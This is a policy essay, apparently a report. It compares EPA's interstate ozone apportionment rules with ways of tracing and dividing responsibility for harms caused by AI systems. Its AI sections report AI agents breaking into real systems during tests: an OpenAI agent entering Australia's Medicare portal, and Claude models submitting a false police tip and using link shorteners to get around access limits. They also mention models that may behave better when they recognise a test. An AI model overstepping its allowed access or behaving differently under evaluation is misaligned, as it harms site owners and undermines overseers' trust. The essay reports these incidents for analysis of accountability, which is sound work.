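| Stratford, Connecticut | 76.5 | 81 |
| Madison, Connecticut | 73.9 | 82 |
| Houston, Texas | 75.5 | 74 |

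Unusual weather may explain part of the differences, but an error of 8 ppb at Madison is large. Such errors also affect the contributions, because the formula multiplies each share by the design value. The newer version projected 73.3 ppb for Westport in 2023, nearly 7 ppb below the 2021 measurement. If EPA had applied the same shares to the measured value of 80 ppb, Illinois's contribution would have been 0.73 ppb instead of 0.67, and the state would have been linked.

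Nobody can check the shares themselves this way, because no monitor measures Kentucky's part of the ozone. The closest thing to an independent test is tracing the wind backward. For days between 2010 and 2021 when a receptor recorded ozone above the standard, EPA calculated where the air had been during the previous 96 hours, starting from six different heights. If the air seldom crossed a state, that state's link to the receptor would look doubtful. But the paths don't show how much ozone formed along the way, so they can't distinguish a contribution of 0.84 from one of 0.67, and EPA treats them only as qualitative support.

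### How a new version changed the list of linked states

These errors matter a good deal to whether a state near the 0.70 threshold is linked, but not much for a state such as New York, whose contribution at Westport is 18 times the threshold.

Illinois is one of these. In the older version it contributed 0.81 ppb to Westport and was linked. The threshold was slightly higher then, at 0.75 ppb, because those rules enforced an earlier ozone standard of 75 ppb. In the newer version Illinois contributed 0.67 ppb and was not linked. The lower design value explains part of the drop, but with its old share of 1.03% Illinois would still have contributed about 0.76 ppb, enough for a link. Losing the Westport link made no practical difference to Illinois, because one link is enough to bring a state into step 3, and Illinois was also linked to Stratford, at 0.72 ppb, and to Kenosha County, Wisconsin,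 at 19.09 ppb.

Other states had no such second link. Between the proposed and final plans of 2023, EPA changed the model and its definition of a receptor, and six states changed status. Arizona, Iowa and New Mexico became linked to receptors that the model projected. Kansas and Tennessee reached the threshold only at monitors EPA had added because of recent readings there. Wyoming lost its link. EPA's final finding covered 23 states and left out all six. States have since gone to court over which version of the model EPA may use.

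Wyoming's largest contribution in the new version was 0.68 ppb, at a monitor in Douglas County, Colorado. That was 0.02 ppb below the threshold, while the model's average error at that site on high-ozone days was about 5 ppb.

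## Tracing an AI harm back to the places it came from

EPA has to model how pollution gets from Kentucky to Connecticut because measuring ozone doesn't show where it came from. Some AI harms can be traced without a model, because a computer can record exactly what a program did. The company that ran an AI agent usually has the records needed to look up which agent sent a request, when, and on whose instructions.

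The AI equivalents of EPA's inventory, tags and transport model would be a list of the systems running in each place, a label on what they do or produce, and a way to follow their actions to the victim. Nobody has a complete version of any of these, though several kinds of records provide parts of them.

### What each kind of record can prove

The best evidence is usually the developer's own log, or *transcript*, of an agent's run. It can contain the instructions, the model's written reasoning and every action it took, which is enough to connect a harm to a particular model and task. But the right transcript can be hard to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which the company's Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. The search missed a fourth case,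 from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It rated only the same four cases as serious. The result is reassuring, but it relies on a Claude model to recognize misconduct by Claude models, and an affected jurisdiction couldn't have run the search itself.

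Outsiders have to work from the traces that agents leave on other people's computers. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examines the public records of a web security service that agents had used to get around limits on their internet access. It reports attempts to hack three data providers. It links two of the attempts, including one on an Australian health agency, to agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own, because the targets, tactics and timing matched. It also warns that the public records are incomplete.

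A week later, the same group reported in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026) that Canada's national archive had received 899 requests through a Portuguese web archive, 13 of them apparent attacks. The pattern resembled that of OpenAI's agents, but the group would not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. Canada could therefore tell that the requests had come through Portugal, but not who was responsible for them.

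More than 10,000 requests to a US Department of Education website carried a tag beginning with "oai". This suggests that they came from OpenAI, but anyone can add such a tag. An *agent identifier* would be harder to fake. The company running the agent signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature with a matching public key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests this way since 2025. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes also tying an agent's actions to a person or company that can answer for them. But an identifier works only if the operator uses it, and a request that passes through another website may arrive with that site's identity instead.

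Other labels apply to what a model produces. *Content provenance* attaches a signed record to a file showing which tool made it, but a screenshot of the file loses the record. A *watermark* is part of the content itself. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that secretly marks part of the vocabulary as "green" before each word and nudges the model toward the green words. If half of the vocabulary is green, an ordinary text of 200 words should contain about 100 green words. The odds of 140 or more appearing by chance are less than one in ten million.

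A watermark can show that a particular company's model wrote a fake news story, but not who asked for it, and heavy rewording can remove the watermark. Watermarks also don't help much with a computer break-in, which may leave no text to examine.

Cloud companies' records can show where a computation ran and who paid for it. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) proposes a physical check for chips whose owners might lie about where they are. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, because no signal travels faster than light. The check shows roughly where the chip is, but not what it was doing.

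Incident reports and databases come last in the chain, since somebody must first notice the harm. The public AI Incident Database relies largely on news stories. Counting its entries by company would be a poor way to divide responsibility, because a developer that searches its logs and publishes the results would look worse than one that never searched. Legally required reports have a similar weakness. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, starting when the developer discovers the incident.

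### The breach of the Medicare portal

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

The agent's task was to research medical spending. After it failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, another government body, it turned to the portal, which Services Australia runs. It got in and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, personal information or passwords.

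OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed Services Australia on September 10, but it used an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the security flaw on September 15, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

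Once OpenAI had found the right run, it was easy to say which company was responsible. OpenAI was the agent's developer, deployer and user, so there was no outside customer to share the blame. OpenAI acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorization "during internal training and evaluation".

### Choosing the place

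The good neighbor provision applies to states, so tracing the breach to a company would not be enough. A similar law for AI would need to name a place, and several have a claim:

| Place | Its claim to be the source | Where the law already uses a similar rule |
|---|---|---|
| California | OpenAI has its headquarters there | International aviation law, which makes the country where an airline has its main base responsible for some of its safety oversight |
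| Delaware | OpenAI is incorporated there | Company law, which generally follows the place of incorporation |
| Wherever the servers were | The agent's computations ran there | Air pollution law, which looks at where the chimney stands |
| Wherever the staff who started the run were | They set the agent to work | Criminal law, which often looks at where a person acted |
| Any country whose websites relayed the requests | The requests appeared to come from there | None in air pollution law, which ignores states that smoke merely crosses |
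| The user's location | None here, because OpenAI set the task itself | Laws against fraud, which can reach a swindler wherever the tools came from |
| Australia | The portal had a security flaw, and the harm occurred there | Injury law, which often applies the law of the place of injury |

More evidence wouldn't settle which of these places the harm came from. Even if OpenAI published every log, the address of every server and the whereabouts of every employee involved, each place would have the same claim to be the source as before. Somebody has to pick a rule. Under air pollution law, pollution has long been assigned to the place where it is emitted, and this now seems so natural that few people notice it was a choice. The choice still matters, because the exhaust from xAI's turbines in Southaven counts as Mississippi's, although the computers they power are in Tennessee.

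A rule based on servers would most closely resemble the rule for chimneys, but it would be easy to evade. A company can't move a power plant quickly, but it may be able to run the same agent in another state by renting different computers. Headquarters are harder to move, but a rule based on them would assign a large share of the world's AI incidents to California, including those that a company's foreign customers helped to cause. A legislature could also split responsibility between places, though it couldn't determine the right split from the logs.

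### How long detection takes

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a set of smaller incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal.

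Anthropic told a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the forms the model submitted was for tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia, and in it the model claimed that it might have information about a real killing. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions banned logins, purchases and anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

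Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the date on which Anthropic found the tip in its logs. This allows a comparison with the Medicare breach:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the developer told the people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 (within 54 days) | September 10 (after 83 days) |
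| False tip in Philadelphia | July 18 | September 28 (after 72 days) | October 7 (after 81 days) |
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | January | August (after about 7 months) | By September 9 |

The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had the tip in their records all along but no reason to look for it, and Services Australia also seems to have learned of its breach from the developer. In these cases, the source found the harm and chose when to tell the victim, whereas with ozone the affected state's own monitor detects the problem first.

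The delays may understate the problem, because the table can include only incidents that developers eventually found. But these incidents were minor, and a victim would notice a hospital shutting down much sooner than a stray form. Anthropic withheld the names of the organizations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't use the report to count harms by place.

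### When several parties contribute

OpenAI was solely responsible for running the Medicare agent, but other incidents have involved several organizations. All four of Anthropic's break-ins occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. The test environment was supposed to be offline, and Claude was told in its instructions that it was, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two organizations.

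Another case crossed a border. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An American company had trained the model and a British agency had agreed to run it under those conditions, which leaves open how much of the harm came from each country.

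An invented case makes the arithmetic easier. A developer in California releases an agent that tends to work around restrictions. A deployer in Ireland gives it unlimited internet access. A user in Brazil tells it to get a hospital's prices by any means necessary. The agent breaks into the hospital's network, in Australia, and causes $12 million of damage. Suppose investigators can establish what would have happened if some of the three had behaved properly:

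| Who was at fault | Damage ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Nobody, or any one of the three alone | 0 |
| Developer and deployer | 10 |
| Developer and user | 8 |
| Deployer and user | 0 |
| All three | 12 |

Switching off one fault at a time, as EPA did with states' emissions in 1998, attributes 12 to the developer, because a well-behaved agent would have done no damage. It attributes 12 − 8 = 4 to the deployer and 12 − 10 = 2 to the user. The total is 18, but the damage was only 12. In the earlier ozone example, the same method accounted for only 12 of 30 ppb, because each state's pollution could largely take the place of the other's. Here some of the damage required more than one fault, so the method counts it more than once.

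Equal division gives each party 4. The shares add up to the total, and the method requires only a list of the parties, but a company can manipulate that list. If two firms did the deployer's work, each of the four parties would be responsible for 3, and the developer's share would fall although its conduct was the same.

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a compromise between the two. Imagine the faults occurring one at a time, and charge each party for the damage that its fault adds. The amount depends on the order, so the method averages over every possible order:

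| Order of the faults | Developer adds | Deployer adds | User adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, deployer, user | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Developer, user, deployer | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Deployer, developer, user | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Deployer, user, developer | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| User, developer, deployer | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| User, deployer, developer | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **7** | **3** | **2** |

In general, write $N$ for the set of all $n$ parties and $v(S)$ for the damage when only the parties in group $S$ are at fault. The share of party $i$ is

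$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is what party $i$ adds to the group, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly that group comes before $i$. For the developer, this gives

$$\frac{1}{3}(0) + \frac{1}{6}(10) + \frac{1}{6}(8) + \frac{1}{3}(12) = 7$$

| Contributor | Switching off | Equal division | Shapley value |
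|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (California) | 12 | 4 | 7 |
| Deployer (Ireland) | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| User (Brazil) | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| **Total** | **18** | **12** | **12** |

The Shapley shares always add up to the total. Two parties that make the same difference get the same share, and a party that never makes a difference gets nothing. In the ozone example, each of the two upwind states gets (24 + 6) / 2 = 15 ppb, which is also what tagging gives.

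Investigators observe only one of the figures that the method needs, the $12 million, and have to estimate the rest. This is easier for AI than for most accidents, because the developer can rerun the same agent in a sealed copy of the network with a different instruction or less access. It would need many runs, since the same setup doesn't always produce the same result. In the UK tests, about four runs in five caused no such harm. The number of combinations also grows quickly, from 8 with three parties to 1,024 with ten.

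Reruns can't determine what "behaving properly" means, and the definition can greatly change each party's share. Suppose the developer argues that if it had not released its agent, the deployer would have used a rival's with the same flaw. If investigators accept this comparison, the developer makes no difference to the damage, and its share falls from 7 to 0. The deployer's share rises to 7 and the user's to 5. The rival could make the same argument, so a regulator would probably want to reject it, but rejecting it would be a decision about responsibility, like EPA's decision to attribute to exhaust the ozone that exhaust and tree emissions form together.

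### Open models, diffuse harms and future catastrophes

All of this works only if somebody kept a log. People who download an openly released model can run it on their own computers, keep no records and remove any watermarking program that came with it. Investigators might recognize the model from its writing or from files on a seized computer, but that doesn't by itself identify the person who used it to cause the harm, because thousands of people may have copies. The firm in Tran's medical chatbot example has a known name and office, but investigators may have neither for a criminal using the same model at home.

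Diffuse harms raise a different problem, because someone must measure the total harm before it can be divided among companies. OpenAI may know exactly how many people in Florida use ChatGPT without knowing how much critical thinking they have lost, if any. If researchers did measure the total, they could divide it by each company's share of use. California's supreme court did something similar in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), when it let a woman sue the makers of a drug that her mother had taken during pregnancy, although she couldn't identify which company had made the pills. Each company found liable would pay according to its share of the market. Share of use may be a worse measure of harm for chatbots, because one may be far more harmful than another, while the pills were essentially the same whoever made them.

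For a catastrophe that hasn't happened, there are no logs of the event and no damage to measure. It might still be possible to divide the *expected* harm. Insurers do this for hurricanes before they strike, and nuclear engineers do it for reactors. The calculation could even be easier than it looks, for the same reason that EPA uses its ozone model in a relative sense. Take the risk that someone uses a model to help make a biological weapon, and suppose the yearly risk from developer $i$ is

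$$p_i = a \times f_i \times d$$

where $a$ is the number of serious attempts a year with each developer's model, $f_i$ is the chance that the developer's safeguards fail, and $d$ is the small chance that an attempt then leads to disaster. Nobody knows $a$ or $d$. But if they are the same for every developer, they cancel when we compare two of them. If testers get past one company's safeguards 6% of the time and another's 2% of the time, the first accounts for 75% of the combined risk, however large or small that risk is.

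This is a good argument, and it probably makes some AI risks easier to apportion than they first appear. But it depends on tests and data that don't exist yet. An outside body would have to run the same tests on every developer's models, including those used only internally. It would also need data on real attackers, who may not spread their attempts evenly. If they learn which safeguards are weaker and make 90% of their attempts against those, the first company's share rises to about 96%. The method also suits misuse by people better than loss of control, because a model that can recognize a test may behave better during it.

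The shares also would not show whether the total is too high. To determine that, somebody still has to estimate $a$ and $d$ and check the estimates against frequent smaller incidents, as hurricane modelers check theirs against past storms. Tran argues that many AI risks have indeterminate probability and severity, unlike risks that insurers can price. Insurers are already trying out policies for losses from chatbots' false statements, where claims can be frequent enough for insurers to learn from them.

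## Deciding which sources must cut, and by how much

After working out each state's share of the ozone at a monitor, EPA decides who must reduce it in two steps. Dozens of states send at least a little ozone to Westport, and writing rules for most of them would achieve almost nothing, so EPA first drops the small contributors. It then decides how much the others must cut. States and companies have fought both steps in court since the 1990s.

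### How small a contribution EPA can ignore

In January 2026 EPA proposed raising the contribution threshold from 0.70 ppb to 1 ppb, arguing that the higher threshold would still capture nearly as much of the ozone from upwind states. Nationally, states above 0.70 ppb accounted for 77% of the ozone that receptors got from upwind states, and states above 1 ppb accounted for 70%. In EPA's newer modelling, the gap is 5 percentage points.

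The same calculation for Westport, with two still higher thresholds on which EPA invited comments, gives these results:

| Threshold | Linked states | Share of upwind ozone they account for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 ppb (1% of the standard) | 10 | 87% |
| 1 ppb | 9 | 85% |
| 2 ppb | 4 | 70% |
| 3.5 ppb (5% of the standard) | 3 | 65% |

Raising the threshold to 1 ppb would exempt only Kentucky, which contributes 0.84 ppb. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told EPA that even a 5% threshold would be justifiable. At Westport, a 5% threshold would leave New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania to deal with the problem alone. EPA had warned in 2018 that a threshold as high as 2 ppb might not address the upwind states' combined contribution.

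Westport is an unusually favorable case for a high threshold, because three large neighbors supply most of its upwind ozone. Iowa calculated that at a monitor in Milwaukee, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 1 ppb loses 17% of the ozone that the lower threshold catches. In an extreme case, thirty states might each send a monitor 0.6 ppb, for a total of 18 ppb, and both thresholds would exempt all of them.

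### Two models, and one is enough to clear a state

The choice of model matters more than the 0.30 ppb between the thresholds. EPA proposed to approve the plans of eight states on the ground that none is linked to a receptor above 1 ppb. Yet four of the eight exceed 1 ppb in the modelling that EPA used for its 2023 plans. Their approval depends on older modelling, which EPA released in March 2018 and the states used when they wrote their plans. With Kentucky, the largest contributions are:

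| State | Older modelling (ppb) | Newer modelling (ppb) |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 0.49 | 1.69 |
| New Mexico | 0.77 | 1.59 |
| Mississippi | 0.79 | 1.32 |
| Nevada | 0.65 | 1.13 |
| Kentucky | 1.52 | 0.84 |

(Nevada's 0.65 is at a California monitor that EPA may not count as a receptor. Elsewhere its highest figure in the older modelling is 0.38.)

Kentucky is the opposite case, because the older modelling links it to a monitor in Harford County, Maryland, and the newer modelling does not. EPA's proposed rule resolves both situations in the state's favor. EPA starts with the modelling the state chose and approves the plan if that modelling shows no link above 1 ppb. If it shows a link, EPA checks the newer modelling and approves the plan if the link is gone. According to EPA's *Proposed Approval of State Plans to Address Cross-State Transport* (2026), the newer modelling can only confirm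 a state's result or remove a link.

Kentucky and Mississippi show how much this helps:

| | Older modelling | Newer modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.70 ppb | Both linked | Both linked |
| Threshold of 1 ppb | Only Kentucky linked | Only Mississippi linked |

No single combination of threshold and model clears both states. The proposal clears both because a state stays linked only if both models link it. If each model had a one-in-five chance of wrongly clearing a state, and their errors were independent, the proposal would have a 36% chance of wrongly clearing it.

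EPA has a reasonable fairness argument, because it told states in 2018 that they could use the older modelling and that a 1 ppb threshold might be acceptable. Two federal appeals courts later faulted it for how it departed from that guidance, but EPA acknowledges that neither court barred it from considering newer information. Former EPA staff objected in the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Proposed Air Quality State Implementation Plans; Approvals and Promulgations* (2026) that the proposal relies on outdated modelling and increases health risks downwind. An upwind state's reliance on old guidance is a good reason to give it more time, but a weaker reason to treat its contribution as small permanently. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Air Transport Rules*, a timeline with entries up to July 2026, lists no final rule.

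### Cuts by share, cuts by cost, and trading

Once a state is linked, EPA has to decide how much of its contribution is "significant". One method is to make each state cut emissions in proportion to its contribution. Another is to make every source install all controls that cost less than a set amount per ton of pollution removed.

In a hypothetical example, ozone at a monitor is 3 ppb above the limit, and each 10,000 tons of emissions cut in either of two upwind states lowers it by 1 ppb. State A contributes 6 ppb and can cut its first 10,000 tons for $1,000 per ton. State B contributes 3 ppb and can cut its first 20,000 tons at the same price. Every further ton costs $5,000 in either state.

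| Method | A cuts (tons) | B cuts (tons) | Cost to A | Cost to B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By share | 20,000 | 10,000 | $60 million | $10 million | $70 million |
| By cost, up to $1,000 a ton | 10,000 | 20,000 | $10 million | $20 million | $30 million |
| By share, with permits trading at $3,000 a ton | 10,000 | 20,000 | $40 million | Gains $10 million | $30 million |

All three methods remove 30,000 tons, which is enough to solve the problem. Cutting by cost saves $40 million, but B cuts twice as much as A although it contributed half as much. Trading also puts the cuts where they are cheapest, but the bigger contributor pays more. The government gives each state's plants permits for the tons they may still emit, and A's plants pay B's to make 10,000 tons of cuts on their behalf.

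Trading works this neatly only if a ton from A and a ton from B do the same damage. Suppose B is farther away, so that 10,000 tons there add only 0.5 ppb of ozone at the monitor. Cutting by share would then lower ozone by 2.5 ppb without the trade, but by only 2 ppb with it. The two states would remove 30,000 tons either way, but the trade would leave people near the monitor worse off because more of the cuts would be in B.

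### What the courts allowed

The good neighbor provision mentions neither cost nor proportion. In its 1998 program, EPA treated as significant only the nitrogen oxides that a state's sources could remove for an average of about $2,000 a ton or less. A federal appeals court accepted this in *Michigan v. EPA* (2000) because the provision's word "significantly" was loose enough to let EPA consider cost.

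In 2005 EPA capped emissions from power plants across 28 eastern states and let the plants trade permits across the region. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air After the CAIR Decision* reports that EPA expected the program and two related rules to bring benefits at least 20 times their cost. North Carolina sued because a regional cap didn't guarantee cuts in the particular states whose pollution reached it. In *North Carolina v. EPA* (2008), the same appeals court agreed that the Act requires each state to stop contributing significantly to pollution in other states, which a regional cap could not ensure. The court later let the program continue until EPA replaced it.

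The 2011 replacement kept trading but gave each state its own limit. In the summer ozone program, a state's plants could together exceed its budget by about a fifth. For each ton above that level, the plants responsible had to hand over three permits instead of one. EPA still set the budgets by cost, and the dispute over this reached the Supreme Court in *EPA v. EME Homer City Generation* (2014).

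The Court upheld the method by six votes to two. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that cutting by share does not work when many upwind states affect many downwind ones. If a state needs to cut 10% to do its share for Maryland and 30% for Connecticut, it will have to cut 30%, which is more than its share for Maryland. Maryland's other contributors could then do less, unless they also had to make larger cuts for other states. Ginsburg also thought cutting by cost was fair, because the states that have done the least so far and still have cheap cuts available would have to cut the most.

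Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, dissented. The Act requires states to prohibit pollution in "amounts" that contribute significantly, and Scalia read this to mean that the required cuts depend on quantity, regardless of cost. In 2001 the Court had refused to let EPA consider cost when setting air standards, because Congress hadn't clearly told the agency to. Scalia described EPA's method as "from each according to its ability". Under that method, two states could contribute the same amount and owe very different cuts, and a state whose cuts were all expensive might owe none. Scalia admitted that calculating proportional cuts would be complicated but trusted EPA to do it.

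This is a strong argument from the text, and the majority answered it mainly by deferring to EPA's reading of an ambiguous law. The Court stopped deferring to agencies in that way in 2024, so although its 2014 decision still stands, EPA may find a new reading of the provision harder to defend. Scalia's own method isn't fully in the text either, since the Act mentions neither proportion nor cost.

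Ginsburg's opinion also barred EPA from making a state cut more than is needed for every downwind state linked to it to meet the standard, or from pushing the state's contribution below the threshold that linked it to those states. On remand in 2015, the appeals court applied this rule and found some of the budgets for 13 states invalid, because EPA's own modelling had shown that air at the monitors linked to those states would meet the standard with smaller cuts.

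The Supreme Court raised another difficulty with setting cuts by cost when it put the 2023 plan on hold in 2024. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, the majority found that EPA had not reasonably explained whether its cost-based cuts would still make sense if some states left the plan. The invented example shows why they might not. With both states in the program, spending up to $1,000 a ton solves the problem. If B drops out, spending up to the same limit achieves only 1 ppb of the 3 ppb reduction needed, and EPA would have to decide whether to ask A for cuts at $5,000 a ton.

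### Half a part per billion at Westport

EPA projected that the whole 2023 plan, covering both power plants and industry, would lower Westport's ozone by 0.46 ppb. That is about 1% of the 41.80 ppb that upwind states send there, and less than the 0.70 ppb that EPA considered enough to investigate a single state.

The figure is small partly because the plan left out cars and trucks, which other federal rules cover. The Congressional Research Service notes that vehicles and other mobile sources produced 55% of the country's nitrogen oxides in 2003, and electric generators 22%. Power plants had also already made many of the cheapest cuts under earlier programs. EPA therefore counts as "significant" only the part of a state's contribution that certain industries can remove at an acceptable cost, which excludes most of the pollution that source apportionment traces to the state.

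Even so, half a part per billion could decide whether the Westport monitor passes. EPA expected its design value to fall from 73.3 in 2023 to 71.3 in 2026 without the plan. The plan would lower that by another 0.46 to about 70.8, which counts as 70, so the monitor would pass. With weather that favors ozone, the projection for 2026 is 71.5, and the plan would bring it to almost exactly 71.0, the level at which the monitor starts to fail. The plan was a modest last step after larger reductions from other causes, and its projected effect is far too small to confirm from one monitor's readings.

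### Size thresholds for AI developers

AI laws also exempt small sources, but they measure the size of the developer or its model instead of its contribution to any harm.

| Law | Computing power used in training | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than $10^{26}$ operations | More than $500 million for the strictest duties |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than $10^{26}$ operations | More than $500 million |
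| European Union, AI Act | More than $10^{25}$ operations | None |

An operation here is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, might perform about $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second in practice. Reaching $10^{26}$ would take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. Reaching the European threshold, which is a tenth as many operations, would cost about $14 million.

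Computing power is a convenient basis for a threshold because a developer knows the figure before training begins and can't easily hide a run large enough to cross it. But it is becoming a worse measure of what a model can do. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, about 27 months after a model just reached California's threshold, a developer could match its performance with a tenth of the computing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with roughly $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is below all three thresholds.

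A revenue threshold spares companies that can't afford a compliance department, but a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing would also escape California's strictest duties. It would still have to report critical safety incidents if its model were above the computing threshold.

These gaps are more serious than the equivalent gap for ozone. If EPA releases Kentucky, Westport loses at most 0.84 ppb of possible improvement, whereas an exempt AI developer could cause an entire disaster by itself. An exemption for small developers is therefore safe only to the extent that they can't build dangerous models. A threshold like EPA's would work better for common harms that add up, such as fraud. A regulator could ignore companies whose models account for less than 1% of the losses, if somebody could trace them.

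The European law partly addresses the problem by treating $10^{25}$ training operations as only a presumption of high capability. A developer may argue that its model is less capable than presumed, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model that is unusually capable. California's law requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, starting in 2027. Regulators could sensibly use computing power to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which developers owe the heavier duties. This approach would still miss a dangerous model trained with too little computing power to be tested.

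### Setting safety duties by cost

A regulator that set AI safety duties the way EPA sets cuts would require every measure that costs less than a certain amount per unit of risk removed. Lowering the yearly probability of a $10 trillion disaster by 1 in 100,000 is worth $100 million a year. A safeguard that achieves this for $20 million is clearly worth having, but it would not be if it lowered the probability by only 1 in 10 million, which is worth $1 million.

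The developer knows the $20 million figure but not which of the two probabilities is right, and nobody else does either, though they differ by a factor of 100. EPA can calculate a cost per ton because instruments in the chimney measure the tons emitted, but no instrument measures the probability of disaster.

A regulator could avoid this by requiring measures that some developers have already shown to be practical. For instance, it could require other developers to search their logs for break-ins, as Anthropic did, if the cost per transcript is modest. Such a rule would demand the most from the companies that had done the least, as Ginsburg argued about power plants. It would be a good minimum requirement, and probably the easiest to introduce soon.

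But the cuts that companies can afford may not be enough. The 2005 power plant program was expected to produce benefits worth at least 20 times its cost, which suggests that EPA could have required much deeper cuts before the extra cost outweighed the extra benefit. An AI regulator that considered only what companies could comfortably afford might stop even earlier, because the largest losses would fall on people who are not its constituents.

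Another option is to require a set amount of effort. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety. An auditor could check this fairly easily, though there would be arguments over what counts as safety research. But a company can spend that third badly, just as a power plant can buy an expensive filter that doesn't work.

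### When a duty is excessive

The rule against requiring larger cuts than the downwind problem calls for would be hard to apply to AI. A court can use a monitor's projected design value, the pollution figure compared with the federal air quality standard, to check whether smaller cuts would have met that standard. AI risk has no such standard, so a court would have no comparable way to check whether a duty required too much.

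A numerical standard would only partly help. Suppose the limit is a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, and a regulator's best estimate for one developer is 1 in 20,000. The developer appears to have done twice as much as necessary. But if the plausible range runs from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200,000, the true probability may be well above the limit.

Ginsburg allowed for this sort of uncertainty, writing that EPA must also avoid requiring too little and needs some leeway to balance that error against requiring too much. For ozone, the two errors do roughly similar harm, because cutting an unnecessary ton wastes money and failing to cut a necessary one leaves the air a little worse for a season. For a catastrophe, requiring too little could be far worse and impossible to correct later, so a regulator would have good reason to insist on a wide safety margin. It should also relax the duty when better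 evidence shows that the danger is smaller. Otherwise the margin would become a permanent restriction that nobody has to justify, which the limit on EPA was meant to prevent.

### Why trading suits tons better than disasters

Unlike a fixed rule, tradable permits give developers a reason to keep improving safety after they meet the requirement, because they can profit by selling the permits they don't need. To use this approach for AI, regulators would have to decide what a permit allows its owner to do.

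A permit might allow a certain probability of disaster, say one in a million a year. In theory such permits could work, because the expected number of disasters is the sum of the developers' separate probabilities, whoever holds the permits. In practice a company could claim a much lower probability than it had, and decades might pass before anything proved the claim wrong. A power plant that exceeds its permits has to hand over more of them afterwards, but some disasters might leave nobody to enforce that penalty.

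A total probability also hides whether failures would happen together. Imagine ten developers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a failure that causes $1 billion of damage:

| | Failures are independent | All ten share one flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage in a year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Chance that five or more fail in the same year | About 1 in 40 million | 1 in 100 |
| Damage if the shared flaw causes a failure | Does not apply | $10 billion |

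The permits would look the same in both columns. But ten failures at once could do much more than ten times the harm of one, for example if every hospital in a region lost its computers and none could take another's patients. Trading might even make simultaneous failures more likely, if developers all bought the cheapest safeguard from the same supplier.

Defenders of trading could cite catastrophe bonds, which show that markets can price rare, correlated risks. Buyers earn interest in normal years and lose their money if a major hurricane strikes. But investors price these bonds with models that decades of storms have tested, and the bonds pay for a hurricane's damage without making the hurricane less likely.

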